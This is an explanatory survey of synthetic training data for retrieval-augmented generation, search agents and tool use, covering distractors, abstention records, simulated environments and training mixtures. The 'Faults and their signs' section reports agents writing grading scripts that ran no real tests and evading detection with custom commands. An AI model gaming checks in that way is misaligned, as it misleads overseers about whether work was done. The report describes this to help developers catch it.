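Developers can train these skills separately. *A Library of LLM Intrinsics for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Danilevsky, Greenewald and colleagues, 2025) describes adapters (small sets of added weights) that IBM trained for one of its Granite models, including one each for query rewriting, answerability and citation. The rewriting adapter raised the share of relevant passages that appeared in the top 20 search results from 44% to 66% on 260 questions that made sense only with the earlier turns of a conversation. Rewrites by people also reached 66%. People wrote this adapter's training conversations, so the result is little evidence of how well synthetic data works. IBM trained the answerability adapter on a mix of human and synthetic conversations, and the citation adapter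 on synthetic ones.

### From a document to training records

A typical procedure has six steps:

1. Sample documents and split them into passages.
2. Have a model write questions about a passage.
3. Have a model answer each question from that passage alone, with a citation.
4. Add distractors, which are passages that look relevant but don't contain the answer, and shuffle the order.
5. Create unanswerable variants by leaving out the passage with the answer.
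6. Check that the cited passage supports every sentence of the answer.

Suppose the document is an invented manual: "The Marlow 3 garden pump moves 12 litres a minute. Clean the filter every 30 days. The warranty lasts two years and excludes frost damage." A model writes the question "I left my Marlow 3 outside in January and ice cracked the casing. Will the maker fix it for free?" There are two distractors. One is the manual for the Marlow 5, whose warranty includes frost damage, and the other is a page of advice on draining pumps before winter. The developer can now make three records from the same question:

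| Record | Passages in the prompt | Target answer |
|---|---|---|
| Answerable | 1: Marlow 3 manual | "No. The warranty excludes frost damage (passage 1)." |
| Distracted | 1: Marlow 5 manual; 2: winter advice; 3: Marlow 3 manual | "No. The warranty excludes frost damage (passage 3)." |
| Unanswerable | 1: winter advice; 2: Marlow 5 manual | "These documents don't cover the Marlow 3's warranty." |

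The unanswerable record is useful because a careless model would use the Marlow 5 manual to promise a free repair. A passage about tax law in place of the manual would teach the model much less.

The check in step 6 has to go sentence by sentence. Suppose the generator had written, "The warranty excludes frost damage (passage 3). A new casing costs £40 (passage 3)." The main point is right and both citations lead to the right manual, but the manual contains no prices, so the second sentence fails.

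To test whether a model relies on the passages rather than its memory, a developer can take a passage about a well-known company, replace the chief executive's name with an invented one, and change the target answer to match. A model that answers from memory will get this record wrong. The records about the invented pump can't test this, because the model has no stored information about the pump that could conflict with the passages.

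Good distractors are hard to choose because the passages most similar to the right one may also contain the answer. In *Teaching Nemotron Greek*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) ranked passages by similarity to each question, skipped the top few, and dropped any that were nearly identical to the right passage. This left about six distractors per question.

Unanswerable questions are also hard to write from scratch. In *MTRAG*, Katsis, Rosenthal and colleagues (2025) tried to generate them for a set of synthetic conversations, but the model often wrote questions that the documents at least partly answered. Removing the passage that answers an existing question is more reliable, provided no other passage in the record contains the answer.

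### Training with distractors

Zhang, Patil and colleagues (2024), in *RAFT*, carried out an early test of training with distractors. Each record held a question, one "golden" document containing the answer, and four distractors. The target was a chain of reasoning, written by GPT-4, that quoted the golden document word for word before giving the answer. The researchers fine-tuned Llama 2, a model with 7 billion parameters, and compared it with a copy trained on questions and answers without any documents. The scores are percentages:

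| Model | HotpotQA (facts from several Wikipedia pages) | PubMed QA (yes-or-no medical questions) | Hugging Face (choosing software calls) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, given documents | 0.03 | 58.8 | 26.4 |
| Trained without documents, tested without them | 6.4 | 59.7 | 61.1 |
| Trained without documents, tested with them | 4.4 | 71.6 | 42.6 |
| RAFT, given documents | 35.3 | 73.3 | 74.0 |
| GPT-3.5, given documents | 41.5 | 71.6 | 29.1 |

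The untrained model scored near zero on HotpotQA mostly because the style of its answers didn't match the reference answers. In the two middle rows, the model trained without documents did worse on HotpotQA and Hugging Face when given documents, so it had not learned how to use them.

The quoted reasoning accounted for part of the gain. Without it, RAFT's score fell to 25.6 on HotpotQA and 59.1 on Hugging Face, though it rose slightly on another set of software calls. The best number of distractors ranged from one for HotpotQA to three for Natural Questions, a set of general-knowledge questions.

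In some of RAFT's training records, Zhang and colleagues removed the document containing the answer but kept the answer itself, to make the model memorise it. The best share of records that included the document ranged from 40% to 100%, depending on the dataset. Removing the document suited their goal of answering questions about a fixed collection that the model had already seen in training. Most developers should not copy this, because in a general assistant the same records would teach the model to answer confidently when the passages don't contain the answer.

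### Training a model to cite and abstain

Kirouane and Petrocheilos used abstentions for such cases instead. Their 40,000 records each had a question in Greek, and most had the right passage, two to five distractors, and a short answer with a citation. About a fifth had only distractors and a target that declined to answer. The researchers mixed these records with about 207,000 general instruction examples, most of them in Greek, and fine-tuned an NVIDIA model with 30 billion parameters. They tested it on 4,946 questions about Greek Wikipedia, each with 8 to 40 passages:

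| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Attempted answers judged correct | 29.4% | 66.9% |
| Answers fully supported by the passages | 25.2% | 84.5% |
| Unanswerable questions declined | 1.2% | 30.5% |
| Answerable questions wrongly declined | 0.4% | 3.4% |

Both versions of the model had the same prompt, which told them to cite passages and to decline if the answer was absent. If wrong refusals count as errors, correctness still rises from 28.7% to 64.3%, only a slightly smaller gain. But some of the gain may come from better Greek rather than from the RAG records, since 84% of the training examples were general instructions and the researchers didn't test a model trained on those alone.

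Shuffling the passages seems to have worked. Before training, accuracy fell steadily from 31.9% to 26.1% as the right passage moved from early to late in the prompt, and after training this decline disappeared. Accuracy still fell as the number of passages grew, from 76.5% with 8 passages to 59.3% with 40. This may be partly because no training record had more than six passages.

The trained model was still poor at abstaining and answered about 70% of the unanswerable questions. The abstention records used only two stock sentences, so they gave the model little variety to learn from. All the remaining records cited exactly one passage, so the data also couldn't teach the model to combine evidence from several passages.

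### Conversations and IBM's Granite models

The relevant passages change as users ask follow-up questions. *Multi-Document Grounded Multi-Turn Synthetic Dialog Generation* (Lee, Gunasekara and colleagues, 2024) describes an IBM pipeline that reproduces this. The open model Mixtral 8x7B writes a question of a chosen type, such as a comparison, a follow-up or a correction. A retriever fetches passages, Mixtral answers from them, and the process repeats for the next turn. The pipeline then discards the answers that Mixtral judges to be wrong.

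When the researchers showed Mixtral three examples of a comparison question, only 5% of the questions it wrote were comparisons. When they told it to reason through the document before writing a question, over 90% of its questions were of the requested type.

People checked 712 turns and found 73.1% of the answers correct. For answerable questions, 83.6% were correct, which implies that only about one in eight unanswerable questions got a correct response. Mixtral presumably answered most of the unanswerable questions when it should have abstained.

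Training on the data still improved the model's answers. On a benchmark with retrieved passages, Lee and colleagues measured how much a model's answers overlapped with human ones, on a scale from 0 to 1. Llama 2 with 13 billion parameters scored 0.122 without further training, 0.145 after training on human conversations, 0.153 on unfiltered synthetic ones, and 0.225 on filtered ones. The filtered set also left out the unanswerable questions, so the judge's filtering may not explain all of the last gain. On a different benchmark with very short reference answers, training on human data scored higher than training on synthetic data (0.811 to 0.669), probably because it taught the model to be brief.

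IBM generated conversations of this kind to train Granite adapters for citing sources and detecting unsupported claims. For a later model family, IBM's *Granite 4.1 LLMs* describes supervised fine-tuning on about 4.1 million examples, with a judge that automatically rejects any RAG response the retrieved passages don't support. The retriever needs training data too, and *Granite Embedding Multilingual R2 Models* (2026) describes synthetic data for it in 18 languages.

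To evaluate such models, Katsis and colleagues had people talk to a live RAG system and correct its passages and answers as they went. This produced 110 conversations with 842 test questions. A synthetic version of the benchmark was less varied, with 4.6 relevant passages per conversation compared with 16.9 in the human version. Every model they tested also scored higher for faithfulness on the synthetic version. A developer who tests only on synthetic conversations will therefore probably overestimate the model.

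*MTRAG-UN* (Rosenthal, Katsis and colleagues, 2026) followed with 666 harder questions. When given the right passages, Granite 4.0 Small nearly matched the best model, GPT-OSS-120B, on an automatic comparison with reference answers (0.45 against 0.46). It was far behind when models graded the answers (0.55 against 0.76), though GPT-OSS-120B was one of the graders.

GPT-OSS and DeepSeek-V3 often abstained correctly on unanswerable questions, which no model in the earlier study had done well. But models consistently did badly on underspecified questions, such as one about a fast-food chain the user doesn't name. They tended to guess what the user meant when they should have asked. None of the three pump records teaches a model to ask, so a developer would need a fourth type of record.

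### Questions that take many searches

In the simplest form of RAG, the system searches once and the model reads the results. A search agent decides what to search for, reads what it finds, and searches again. Training a search agent requires questions that a single search can't answer, which are slow and expensive for people to write.

*OpenSeeker* (2026) presents a search agent whose developers released all its training data. Their pipeline builds questions in four steps:

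1. Take a group of connected pages from a graph of the web.
2. Extract the important people, places and things, and the relations between them.
3. Have a model write a question that requires following several of these relations.
4. Obscure the details that would let an agent skip steps with one well-chosen search.

Suppose one page names Ada Finch as the designer of the Marlow 3 garden pump, another shows that she studied at Corbel College, and a third places the college in the town of Tarn. The first version of the question might be "In which town did the designer of the Marlow 3 study?" The obscured version would replace the pump's name with a description, such as "a garden pump that moves 12 litres a minute", so the agent would have to identify the pump before it could look for the designer.

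Other systems control difficulty more directly. *Iris* (2026) requires each question to depend on a minimum number of linked relations and removes every detail that an agent could search for directly. The hardest questions in *DeepResearch-9K* (2026) are meant to need at least 15 searches.

Obscuring a question can also leave it with several correct answers. Many pumps move 12 litres a minute, for example, but training would mark all but one of them wrong. The pipeline in *Sage S2.1 Flash Technical Report* (2026) has an independent model attempt each question and check for a unique answer, leaked information and shortcuts. Clues that are ambiguous or give too much away are rewritten. Teacher agents then solve the accepted questions with a search engine, a page reader and a code runner, and the pipeline records their steps.

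Many developers also filter for difficulty. *DeepDive* (2025) keeps a question only if a strong model with basic search fails it four times in a row. A question the model solves half the time has a 6% chance of passing this filter (0.5⁴), while one it solves a tenth of the time has a 66% chance (0.9⁴). Like difficulty filters for reasoning problems, this one lets through questions with wrong stored answers, so developers need to check the answers separately.

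### Detecting faults in the data

Generated questions tend to copy the wording of their source. If the question about the cracked pump had been "Does the Marlow 3 warranty exclude frost damage?", a model could have found the answer by matching words. Kirouane and Petrocheilos found that generated questions were also shorter, averaging 68 characters when the generator had no special instructions, compared with about 176 for real users' questions. To address this, they showed the generator examples of real questions.

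A developer can detect copying by comparing a trained retriever with keyword search on both synthetic and real questions. On a ranking score from 0 to 1, Kirouane and Petrocheilos's system beat keyword search by about 0.08 on their synthetic questions but by only about 0.04 on real ones. They don't report how many real questions they used, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

A model may also know the answer already, in which case training on the record reinforces memory as much as reading. The simplest test is to ask the question without the documents and drop the question if the model answers correctly. *IRB* (2026) describes an automatic method of building RAG benchmarks that are hard for leading models to answer without documents. In evaluation, a developer should score whether the passages support an answer separately from whether it is correct. Before training, 29.4% of the Greek model's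 answers were correct but only 25.2% were supported by the passages, so some of the correct answers must have come from memory or luck.

An answer can cite the right passage and still make a claim that the passage doesn't support. In the Greek training data, only 3 of 30,903 answers cited the wrong passage, because a program that had the right passage's position could fill in the passage number. But an audit judged 95.2% of the answers to be fully supported.

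Automatic checks for unsupported claims are useful but far from reliable. Danilevsky and colleagues trained a detector that scores each sentence of a response. It caught 77% of the responses with unsupported claims, and about a third of its alarms were false. GPT-4 Turbo, with only a prompt, caught 91%, but two-thirds of its alarms were false. A developer with plenty of data might prefer prompting GPT-4 Turbo, since throwing away good records does less harm than training on bad ones.

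The judge also needs testing. When Kirouane and Petrocheilos audited their abstention records, a judge marked 20.4% as mistakes, meaning that the passages did contain the answer. They then gave the judge records from which they had removed the right passage, and it marked 23.5% of those as mistakes. Most of the apparent errors were therefore the judge's, and they estimated the true error rate at about 5%.

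Abstention data can also make a model decline too often. Katsis and colleagues found that two of the Llama 3.1 models did well on unanswerable questions partly because they said "I don't know" to so many questions. As with over-refusal, a developer has to measure wrong refusals as well as correct ones.

IBM's answerability adapter raised the share of unanswerable questions that the system recognised from 8% to 37%, but lowered the share of answerable questions it recognised from 97% to 88%. Danilevsky and colleagues combine the two in a single score, which is 1 for a correct abstention, between 0 and 1 for an answer to an answerable question, depending on how well the passages support it, and 0 for anything else. The adapter raised the average score from 0.50 to 0.57, and to 0.61 when the system also rewrote queries.

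Whether the adapter helps depends on how often users ask questions that the documents can't answer. If u is the share of unanswerable questions, the reported averages give

score without the adapter = 0.08u + 0.75(1 − u)
score with the adapter = 0.37u + 0.70(1 − u)

The adapter scores higher than the original model only when more than about 15% of questions are unanswerable. The benchmark's overall scores imply that about 37% of its questions were, so a company whose documents cover nearly everything its customers ask could get worse results with the same adapter than without it.

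## Generating data to teach tool use

Unlike a model that only answers from retrieved passages, a model that uses tools must also act, and some actions, such as sending a refund, are hard to reverse. The developer describes each tool in the model's input, giving its name and arguments. The model writes a call in a fixed format, and ordinary software runs the call and adds the result to the model's input.

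Suppose an online shop gives its assistant tools to look up an order, issue a refund and send a replacement. A customer writes that a garden pump arrived cracked. Handling this well takes several skills, and each can fail separately:

| Skill | In the pump shop |
|---|---|
| Deciding whether to call a tool | The complaint needs an order lookup, but a question about how pumps work doesn't. |
| Choosing the tool | The assistant looks up the order before it refunds anything. |
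| Filling in the arguments | It asks for the order number if the customer hasn't given one. |
| Reading the result | The order contains two pumps, so it refunds only the cracked one. |
| Recovering from errors | The lookup fails because the number is a digit short, so it asks the customer to check. |
| Completing a long task | The customer later mentions wanting a replacement instead, and it changes the plan. |

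A developer can teach the first three skills with records of a single call. The others need records of whole tasks, which are much harder to generate and check.

### Toolformer

In *Toolformer*, an early method from Schick, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues (2023), GPT-J wrote its own tool-use data. The researchers gave it a few examples of how to use each of five tools, including a calculator and a Wikipedia search, and it inserted possible calls into ordinary web text. They ran the calls, kept the useful ones, and fine-tuned GPT-J on the text with those calls included.

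A call counted as useful if its result made the text after it easier to predict. Take the sentence "At 9 litres a minute, the 180-litre tank fills in 20 minutes." A calculator call for 180 ÷ 9, placed just before "20", returns 20 and makes that token much more likely. For a call at position i, the loss is

L(z) = −Σⱼ wⱼ log p(xⱼ | z, earlier text)

Here xⱼ are the tokens from position i onwards, z is whatever the model sees in addition to the earlier text, and the weights wⱼ fall from 1/3 for the first token to zero after the fifth. L⁺ is the loss when z contains the call and its result. L⁻ is the smaller of two losses, one with no call and one with the call but no result. The researchers kept the call only if

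L⁻ − L⁺ ≥ τ

With a threshold τ of 1, the result has to make the next five tokens about 2.7 times as likely, on a weighted average. The test includes a comparison with a call that has no result, because the call itself can be a hint. Writing "180 ÷ 9" might make "20" easier to predict even if the calculator never ran.

At a threshold of 1, the filter left 60,974 examples with Wikipedia searches but only 994 with calculator calls. At a threshold of 2, 138 calculator examples remained. Web text apparently has few places where a calculator helps.

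On three sets of statements with a missing fact, the trained model beat the best comparison model of its own size by 5.2 to 18.6 points. It also beat GPT-3, which is about 25 times larger. It called the question-answering tool for 98.1% of the statements, but this is weak evidence that it had learned when to call a tool, because the researchers started a call whenever the token that opens one was among the model's ten most likely next tokens. They also allowed only one call per input, so the model could not use one result to choose the next call.

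### Checking format, execution and meaning

Toolformer's rule needs text after the call to predict, and a user's request has none. Liu, Hoang and colleagues (2024), in *APIGen*, checked the calls directly. They collected 3,673 working tools, most of them public web services. A generator received descriptions of one or more tools and wrote a request along with the calls that would answer it. Each example then had to pass three checks:

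1. Format. A program confirms that the output is well formed and that every tool and argument in it exists.
2. Execution. The call runs without an error.
3. Meaning. Another model reads the request and the results, and judges whether the results give the user what the request asked for.

If a customer asks about orders 812 and 813 but the call looks up only 812, the example passes the first two checks and fails the third.

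Liu and colleagues aimed for 40,000 examples from each of four generators. The table shows how much was left after each check for three of them:

| Generator | After format | After execution | After meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder-33B | 89% | 50% | 34% |
| Mixtral-8x22B | 96% | 83% | 66% |
| DeepSeek-V2-Chat | 98% | 90% | 84% |

The fourth, Mixtral-8x7B, ended at 38%. The weakest generator lost most of its examples because the calls didn't run, often due to a missing argument or one of the wrong type. A developer who can afford only a weak generator can still get good data from it, but will discard most of its output.

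Training on the data raised a 7-billion-parameter model's score on the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard (BFCL) from about 40% to 85.65%. GPT-4o scored 82.94%. Some of the gain probably comes from the data's similarity to the benchmark, because Liu and colleagues modelled their four types of request on the benchmark's categories.

In their ablation, scores fell when the examples that had failed the execution or meaning check were put back into the training set, and they fell more for the smaller of the two models. Filtering seems to matter more for tool calls than for reasoning data, probably because a wrong tool call is one short line with no sound steps to learn from.

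### Conversations with a simulated user

APIGen's examples end after one exchange. A longer conversation is hard to generate in a single pass, because a mistake at any turn can spoil everything after it. *APIGen-MT* (Prabhakar, Liu and colleagues, 2025) therefore determines the correct outcome before generating any conversation. It uses the simulated shop and airline from τ-bench, a benchmark for customer-service agents.

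The first phase produces a blueprint, which contains the user's goal, the correct sequence of actions and the information the user should receive. Software runs the actions and tests them against the company's policies, which Prabhakar and colleagues had translated into code. A committee of models then votes on whether the actions achieve the goal. If a blueprint fails, the generator gets an explanation and tries again. With this feedback, 70% of the tasks succeeded, compared with 28% without it.

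To make longer tasks, the pipeline joins blueprints that have already passed and repeats the policy tests. Two valid tasks can be incompatible, for example if one returns an order and the other cancels it.

In the second phase, one model plays the user and GPT-4o plays the agent. The simulated user knows the goal but not the tools, and reveals details gradually. Prabhakar and colleagues kept a conversation only if the final state of the database and the agent's answers matched the blueprint. Of the simulations, 67% succeeded. The average conversation had seven tool calls and six user turns.

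They trained models of several sizes on these conversations, mixed with other tool-use data. The table gives GPT-4o's better BFCL result of two:

| Model | τ-bench | BFCL v3, overall | BFCL v3, multi-turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained, 70 billion parameters | 56.2% | 78.2% | 75.1% |
| Trained, 8 billion | 46.7% | 72.8% | 69.3% |
| Trained, 1 billion | 21.8% | 58.9% | 43.1% |
| GPT-4o | 52.9% | 72.1% | 47.6% |

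The largest model outperformed GPT-4o, which had played the agent in its training data. This is possible because the filter removed GPT-4o's failures from that data. The τ-bench scores show only that the models can handle new tasks with tools and policies they had trained on. The multi-turn BFCL scores are better evidence of a general skill, although the other training data may account for part of them.

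The trained models were worse at recognizing when none of the available tools fitted the request. In these cases, the 8-billion-parameter model correctly made no call 64% of the time, compared with 84% for GPT-4o. This resembles over-refusal in reverse, and the obvious remedy is similar. Developers can include training records in which the right response is to call no tool.

Over several turns, a model simulating the user can drift from its instructions or simply agree with the agent. Prabhakar and colleagues had the simulated user write four versions of each reply, criticise them and choose the best. On τ-bench's retail tasks, this raised GPT-4o's average score from 62.8% to 67.0% and cut the variance across five trials from 11.1 to 2.6. GPT-4o had not changed, so the simulated user had caused some of its apparent failures.

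A company also needs its agent to succeed every time, not just on average. τ-bench measures this with pass^k, the chance that k attempts at the same task all succeed. An agent with a 45% chance of solving each task has a pass^5 of about 2%, while one that always solves the same 45% of tasks has a pass^5 of 45%. On the airline tasks, the largest trained model succeeded slightly less often than a Claude model on single attempts but had a higher pass^5.

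### Compounding errors

If an agent gets each step right 95% of the time, and any mistake ruins the task, it completes a 20-step task only 36% of the time (0.95²⁰). Developers can improve this by raising its accuracy or by teaching it to repair mistakes. An agent that notices and fixes half of its mistakes has an effective error rate of 2.5% per step and finishes 60% of the tasks. If it fixes four-fifths of them, it finishes 82%. The calculation assumes that mistakes are independent and that the agent can undo them, but it can't undo some mistakes, such as sending a refund to the wrong person.

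An agent can't learn to recover from errors if nothing goes wrong in its training data, so some developers generate failures on purpose. The *Kimi K2 Technical Report* (2025), from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, describes a tool simulator that sometimes returns partial failures and unusual results.

If a trajectory (the full record of an agent's actions and their results) contains a mistake and its repair, SFT teaches the model both, unless the developer leaves the mistaken call out of the training loss. In RL, the agent makes its own mistakes and gets a higher reward when it recovers from them, but training requires an environment that can respond to whatever the agent does.

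### Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3.2

Moonshot's team built its SFT data from tool descriptions. The team took more than 3,000 from real tools that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting models to software. It generated over 20,000 more by having a model branch out from broad fields, such as financial trading and robot control, into specific applications.

The team then created thousands of agents, each with its own instructions and tools, and generated tasks, each with its own rubric. One model played the user, a simulator returned the results of tool calls, and a judge kept only the trajectories that met the rubric. The simulator tracked state, so a change made by one call affected later ones.

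In this part of the pipeline, "real" refers to the source of a tool's description, not necessarily the source of its results. The team acknowledges that simulation has limited fidelity, and it used real execution for coding tasks, where tests show whether the code works. The report credits the tens of thousands of examples the pipeline produced with significant improvements but gives no figures that isolate their effect.

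*DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) describes data for RL and gives a breakdown:

| Type of task | Tasks | Environment | Prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search | 50,275 | Real | Generated |
| Software engineering | 24,667 | Real | Extracted from existing sources |
| Code interpreter | 5,908 | Real | Extracted from existing sources |
| General | 4,417 | Generated | Generated |

DeepSeek reports in its introduction that it generated over 1,800 environments and 85,000 prompts. Its own breakdown shows that about 36% of the prompts were extracted rather than generated, and that only 5% of the tasks take place in the generated environments.

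To build one of those environments, an agent starts with a category such as travel planning, gathers data into a database and writes tools for querying it. It then writes a simple task, a solution and a verification function. The solution can reach the data only through the tools, so the task can't depend on information that the tools don't provide. The agent makes the task harder step by step, adding tools when it needs them and updating the solution and the verification function each time.

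DeepSeek looked for tasks that are hard to solve but easy to check. In one task, a traveller wants a three-day itinerary with no repeated city, hotel or restaurant, and the spending limits on the second day depend on the price of that night's hotel. Finding a valid plan requires searching many combinations, but a few comparisons are enough to check it.

On a random sample of 50 general tasks, DeepSeek's previous model succeeded 12% of the time and GPT-5 Thinking 62%, so the tasks were not trivial. To test whether learning from these tasks transfers, DeepSeek ran RL on the general tasks alone, starting from a model that had finished SFT. Scores improved substantially on three tool-use benchmarks, two of which use MCP. An earlier model, trained with RL only on search and code, showed no such gain. The comparison involves two different models, so it isn't a clean ablation, but it suggests that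 the newer model learned something from 4,417 generated tasks that the earlier one did not learn from a much larger number of search and coding tasks.

### Software tasks from pull requests

Leading developers' reports show that synthetic data is central to RL for agents, but *Mock Worlds, Real Skills* (2026) points out that these developers release neither the datasets nor detailed procedures. Its examples include Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3.2. The most thorough exception is *K2-Horizon* (2026), from the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, which is unrelated to Kimi K2. It describes six open models and comes with code for many of the pipelines that produced their data.

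Its coding tasks start from pull requests, which are proposed changes to software projects. A merged pull request supplies a real problem, a human solution and often a set of tests. The pipeline has five steps:

1. Drop changes that only affect documentation or formatting, then have a model score the rest for quality.
2. Rewrite each change as an instruction that describes the wanted behaviour, and remove any names that would give away the solution.
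3. Have an agent build a sandbox containing the project as it was before the change, along with a script that grades solutions.
4. Accept the task only if the script fails on the original code and passes once the human solution is in place.
5. Have a model attempt the task, and have a judge look for 18 kinds of failure in the attempt, such as a missing package or tests that never run.

About 64,000 environments passed mechanical validation. The team rated 38,000 of them as high quality and used those for RL, so about 40% were still not good enough. DeepSeek's version of the validation adds a useful requirement that the human solution not break any test that passed before.

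For mid-training, the K2-Horizon team had a Qwen model attempt a separate set of tasks based on pull requests. This produced 2.3 million trajectories totaling 70 billion tokens. The team also generated office work from real spreadsheets, documents and slides. In some of those trajectories, a model plays a user who asks for changes after seeing the first draft.

Another set of trajectories shows a coding agent delegating work to other agents. The filter for this set accepts up to five consecutive tool errors if the task succeeded and up to three if it failed. This allows for recovery from errors but removes trajectories in which the agent got stuck. The team found that extensive training on long tasks made its small models prone to getting stuck in repetitive loops, and it needed a further round of preference training to address this.

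### Simulated tools and real execution

Developers can get the results of tool calls in three ways:

| Source of results | Cost | Realism | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live service | High in RL, where agents make many calls | Highest | Delays, outages and results that change |
| Program with its own database | Effort to build, then cheap to run | Depends on the code and data | Missing features and bugs |
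| Model playing the tool | Little to build, but a model call each time | Plausible, not necessarily correct | Contradictions and invented results |

Live services are unreliable. Liu and colleagues kept 3,539 of the 16,464 web services in a public collection, though some of those they removed worked but had poor documentation or took no arguments. *EnvFactory* (2026) notes that live services are costly to use at scale and that network delays can destabilise RL. Live services are more practical for generating a fixed dataset, and *TOUCAN* (2025) presents 1.5 million examples from real MCP environments.

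Many recent projects have chosen the middle option. *AgentOmnia* (2026) argues that environments written in code are more stable and easier to scale than either alternative. Such environments also allow tasks that would be impractical or unsafe on a live website. *Fara-1.5* (2026) uses six generated applications, including email, a calendar and a marketplace, for tasks that need a login or end in an irreversible action. Because the developers control the database, they can check what the agent changed. *Davinci-Tool* (2026) stores a restorable starting state with every example, so anyone with the data can run the task again.

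The number of such environments is growing but still small. *EnvSched* (2026) lists projects with 85, 191 and 1,000 of them, compared with DeepSeek's 1,827.

A developer can use different methods for different tools. *Nanbeige4.2-3B* (2026) keeps web search and access to code repositories live, because their results change too often for a fixed database. It rebuilds other tools in Python and uses a model to simulate those that depend on software too complex to reproduce.

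*ToolSpace* (2026) makes a more basic objection to generated environments. If a model invents both the data and the tools, the tools may not behave like any real interface, and nothing connects the tools in one environment to those in another. *ToolSpace* instead builds tasks from recordings of real tools in use. The *Sage S2.1 Flash Technical Report* describes a compromise that keeps synthetic calls only if their names and argument formats match those of real tools. DeepSeek found that training on invented tools improved scores with unfamiliar ones, which suggests that the objection is not decisive. But the experiment didn't compare invented tools with recorded ones, which might have worked better still.

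### Faults and their signs

Some generated tasks are impossible, for example because the sandbox lacks a package or the instruction requires something that isn't in the database. Every model usually fails these tasks, including strong ones, but the same can happen with a very hard task. A developer can tell the two apart by running the reference solution, which should pass if the task is possible, and by reading the failed attempts. If they all stop at the same installation error, the environment is broken.

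DeepSeek filtered out impossible tasks by keeping only those that its model solved at least once in 100 attempts. A task that the model solves 1% of the time has a 63% chance of passing this filter, so the filter also removes some hard but valid tasks. Starting from real material can prevent some impossible tasks from being generated. *OpenForgeRL* (2026) found that a model asked to invent tasks from nothing tended to produce infeasible or unoriginal ones, so its agents browse existing tasks and files before proposing new tasks.

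A simulator can contradict itself. A model playing the pump shop's database might report that order 812 has shipped and, three calls later, that no such order exists. The agent then learns to distrust correct information or to ignore inconsistencies. A developer can test for this by repeating a lookup when nothing has changed, and by making a change and checking that a later lookup reflects it. For simulated users, the sign is that results vary widely when the same agent repeats the same task, as in the τ-bench trials. Storing the state in a database instead of the model's memory removes most contradictions in simulated tools, but it doesn't prevent the simulated user from contradicting itself.

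Success checks can pass even when the agent hasn't done the task. In the K2-Horizon team's early runs, the agent that built the environments often wrote grading scripts that ran no real tests. Some only checked whether the solution file existed. These scripts still met the acceptance test, which required them to fail on the original code and pass with the human solution. The team added searches for known tricks, but agents got around them with custom commands. The team then added a judge that reads the script and its execution log to confirm that the result comes from real tests.

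A high reward after very few actions is the clearest sign of a faulty check. A developer can also test the check by submitting empty or wrong solutions, which should fail, and a correct solution written differently from the reference, which should pass. Even an accurate check can reward a bad habit if the tasks are too alike. If every customer in the training data deserves a refund, an agent that refunds everyone without reading the policy gets a perfect score. The data must therefore include customers whose requests the agent should turn down.

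Agents also overfit to incidental details of their training environment. In all 2.3 million K2-Horizon coding trajectories, the project was in a folder called /workspace. The trained model kept looking for that folder when the project was somewhere else. On tasks that didn't state the location, it used twice as many commands, and its pass rate fell by 40%. The team varied the folder in later training and added a step in which the agent checks where it is. For its office tasks, it also varied the tool and argument names, the user's name, and the system prompt.

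A developer can detect this kind of overfitting by renaming the tools, moving the files or switching to different agent software, and then rerunning the same tasks. DeepSeek-V3.2 scored between 72% and 74% in several setups on a test of fixing real software problems, so it had probably not overfitted to any one of them. The largest K2-Horizon model, however, struggled with unfamiliar agent software after RL, and its developers tried to fix this with a final round of SFT.

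## Combining the purposes and testing what the data taught

A developer who has built a set of records for each purpose still has to train one model on all of them. The amount of training is limited, so more training on one set leaves less for the others. Each set can also change behaviours it wasn't meant to affect. The developer has to decide how much of each set to include, and then find out how each one changed the model.

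### Two mixtures

The SFT data for Olmo 3's smaller reasoning model is unusually well documented. Adding up the 16 sets that Ettinger and colleagues list gives these amounts:

| Purpose | Records | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics and science | 956,835 | 42.2% |
| Coding | 669,354 | 29.5% |
| Following precise instructions | 358,915 | 15.8% |
| Languages other than English | 98,597 | 4.3% |
| General chat | 89,854 | 4.0% |
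| Safety | 89,642 | 4.0% |
| Other | 5,271 | 0.2% |

These shares depend on whether one counts records or distinct prompts. The largest mathematics set has 752,997 records, but it repeats each question 16 times with different solutions, so it holds only about 47,000 distinct questions. The safety sets don't repeat prompts, and they have nearly twice as many distinct ones.

The list has no category for tool use or RAG. The non-reasoning version of Olmo 3 did train on tool use, in 227,579 of about 2.1 million examples, according to the breakdown that Tice and colleagues reproduce. *Olmo Hybrid* (2026), which describes a later model in the same family, reports tripling the weight of the tool-use data, which by its figures raised tool use from about 2.5% of the reasoning model's SFT tokens to about 7%.

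The training mix for IBM's Granite 4.2, released in August 2026, is larger and much more focused on agents. IBM published the figures in a release post, and *Data Story*, by the data-labelling company Kili Technology, collects them. The mix has about 7.2 million samples and roughly 100 billion tokens. Records of agents at work make up 31.6%, and IBM reports the categories within that part as shares of the part. When those are converted to shares of the whole mix, software engineering by agents is the largest category, at about 22%. Instruction following and coding have 18.8% each, mathematics 14.6%, tool calling about 4% and safety 0.8%. RAG again has no separate category.

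IBM's model card, which Hugging Face's *granite-4.2-30b* page reproduces, lists four sources: public datasets, synthetic data aimed at reasoning and tool calling, agents' traces, and human-written data. It gives no amounts, so outsiders can't tell how much of the mix is synthetic. IBM also ran a second round of SFT on the largest model with extra agentic data, so the percentages may not cover all of that model's training data. IBM Research's announcement, *Granite 4.2 brings native reasoning to enterprise agents*, describes the training stages but gives no SFT amounts.

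### Choosing the shares

Developers mostly find the right shares by trial, since no formula gives them. *Tulu 3* (2024) describes a procedure that later open projects have built on. The team first looked for skills on which models trained on its previous data lagged behind other models. For each skill, it trained a specialised model, ignoring every other score, to estimate how well a general model could do on that skill. It then combined the specialised data mixes and kept adding, removing and shrinking datasets to bring the general model closer to those estimates.

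Trade-offs between purposes can be large. Ettinger and colleagues tried two lopsided versions of Olmo 3's mid-training mix, each with 100 billion tokens. The version weighted towards mathematics, code and reasoning scored 60.8 on mathematics tests, compared with 57.3 for the final mix, but only 69.6 on multiple-choice questions outside science, compared with 77.4. The version weighted towards general questions and answers scored only 27.5 on mathematics and beat the final mix by less than a point on those multiple-choice questions.

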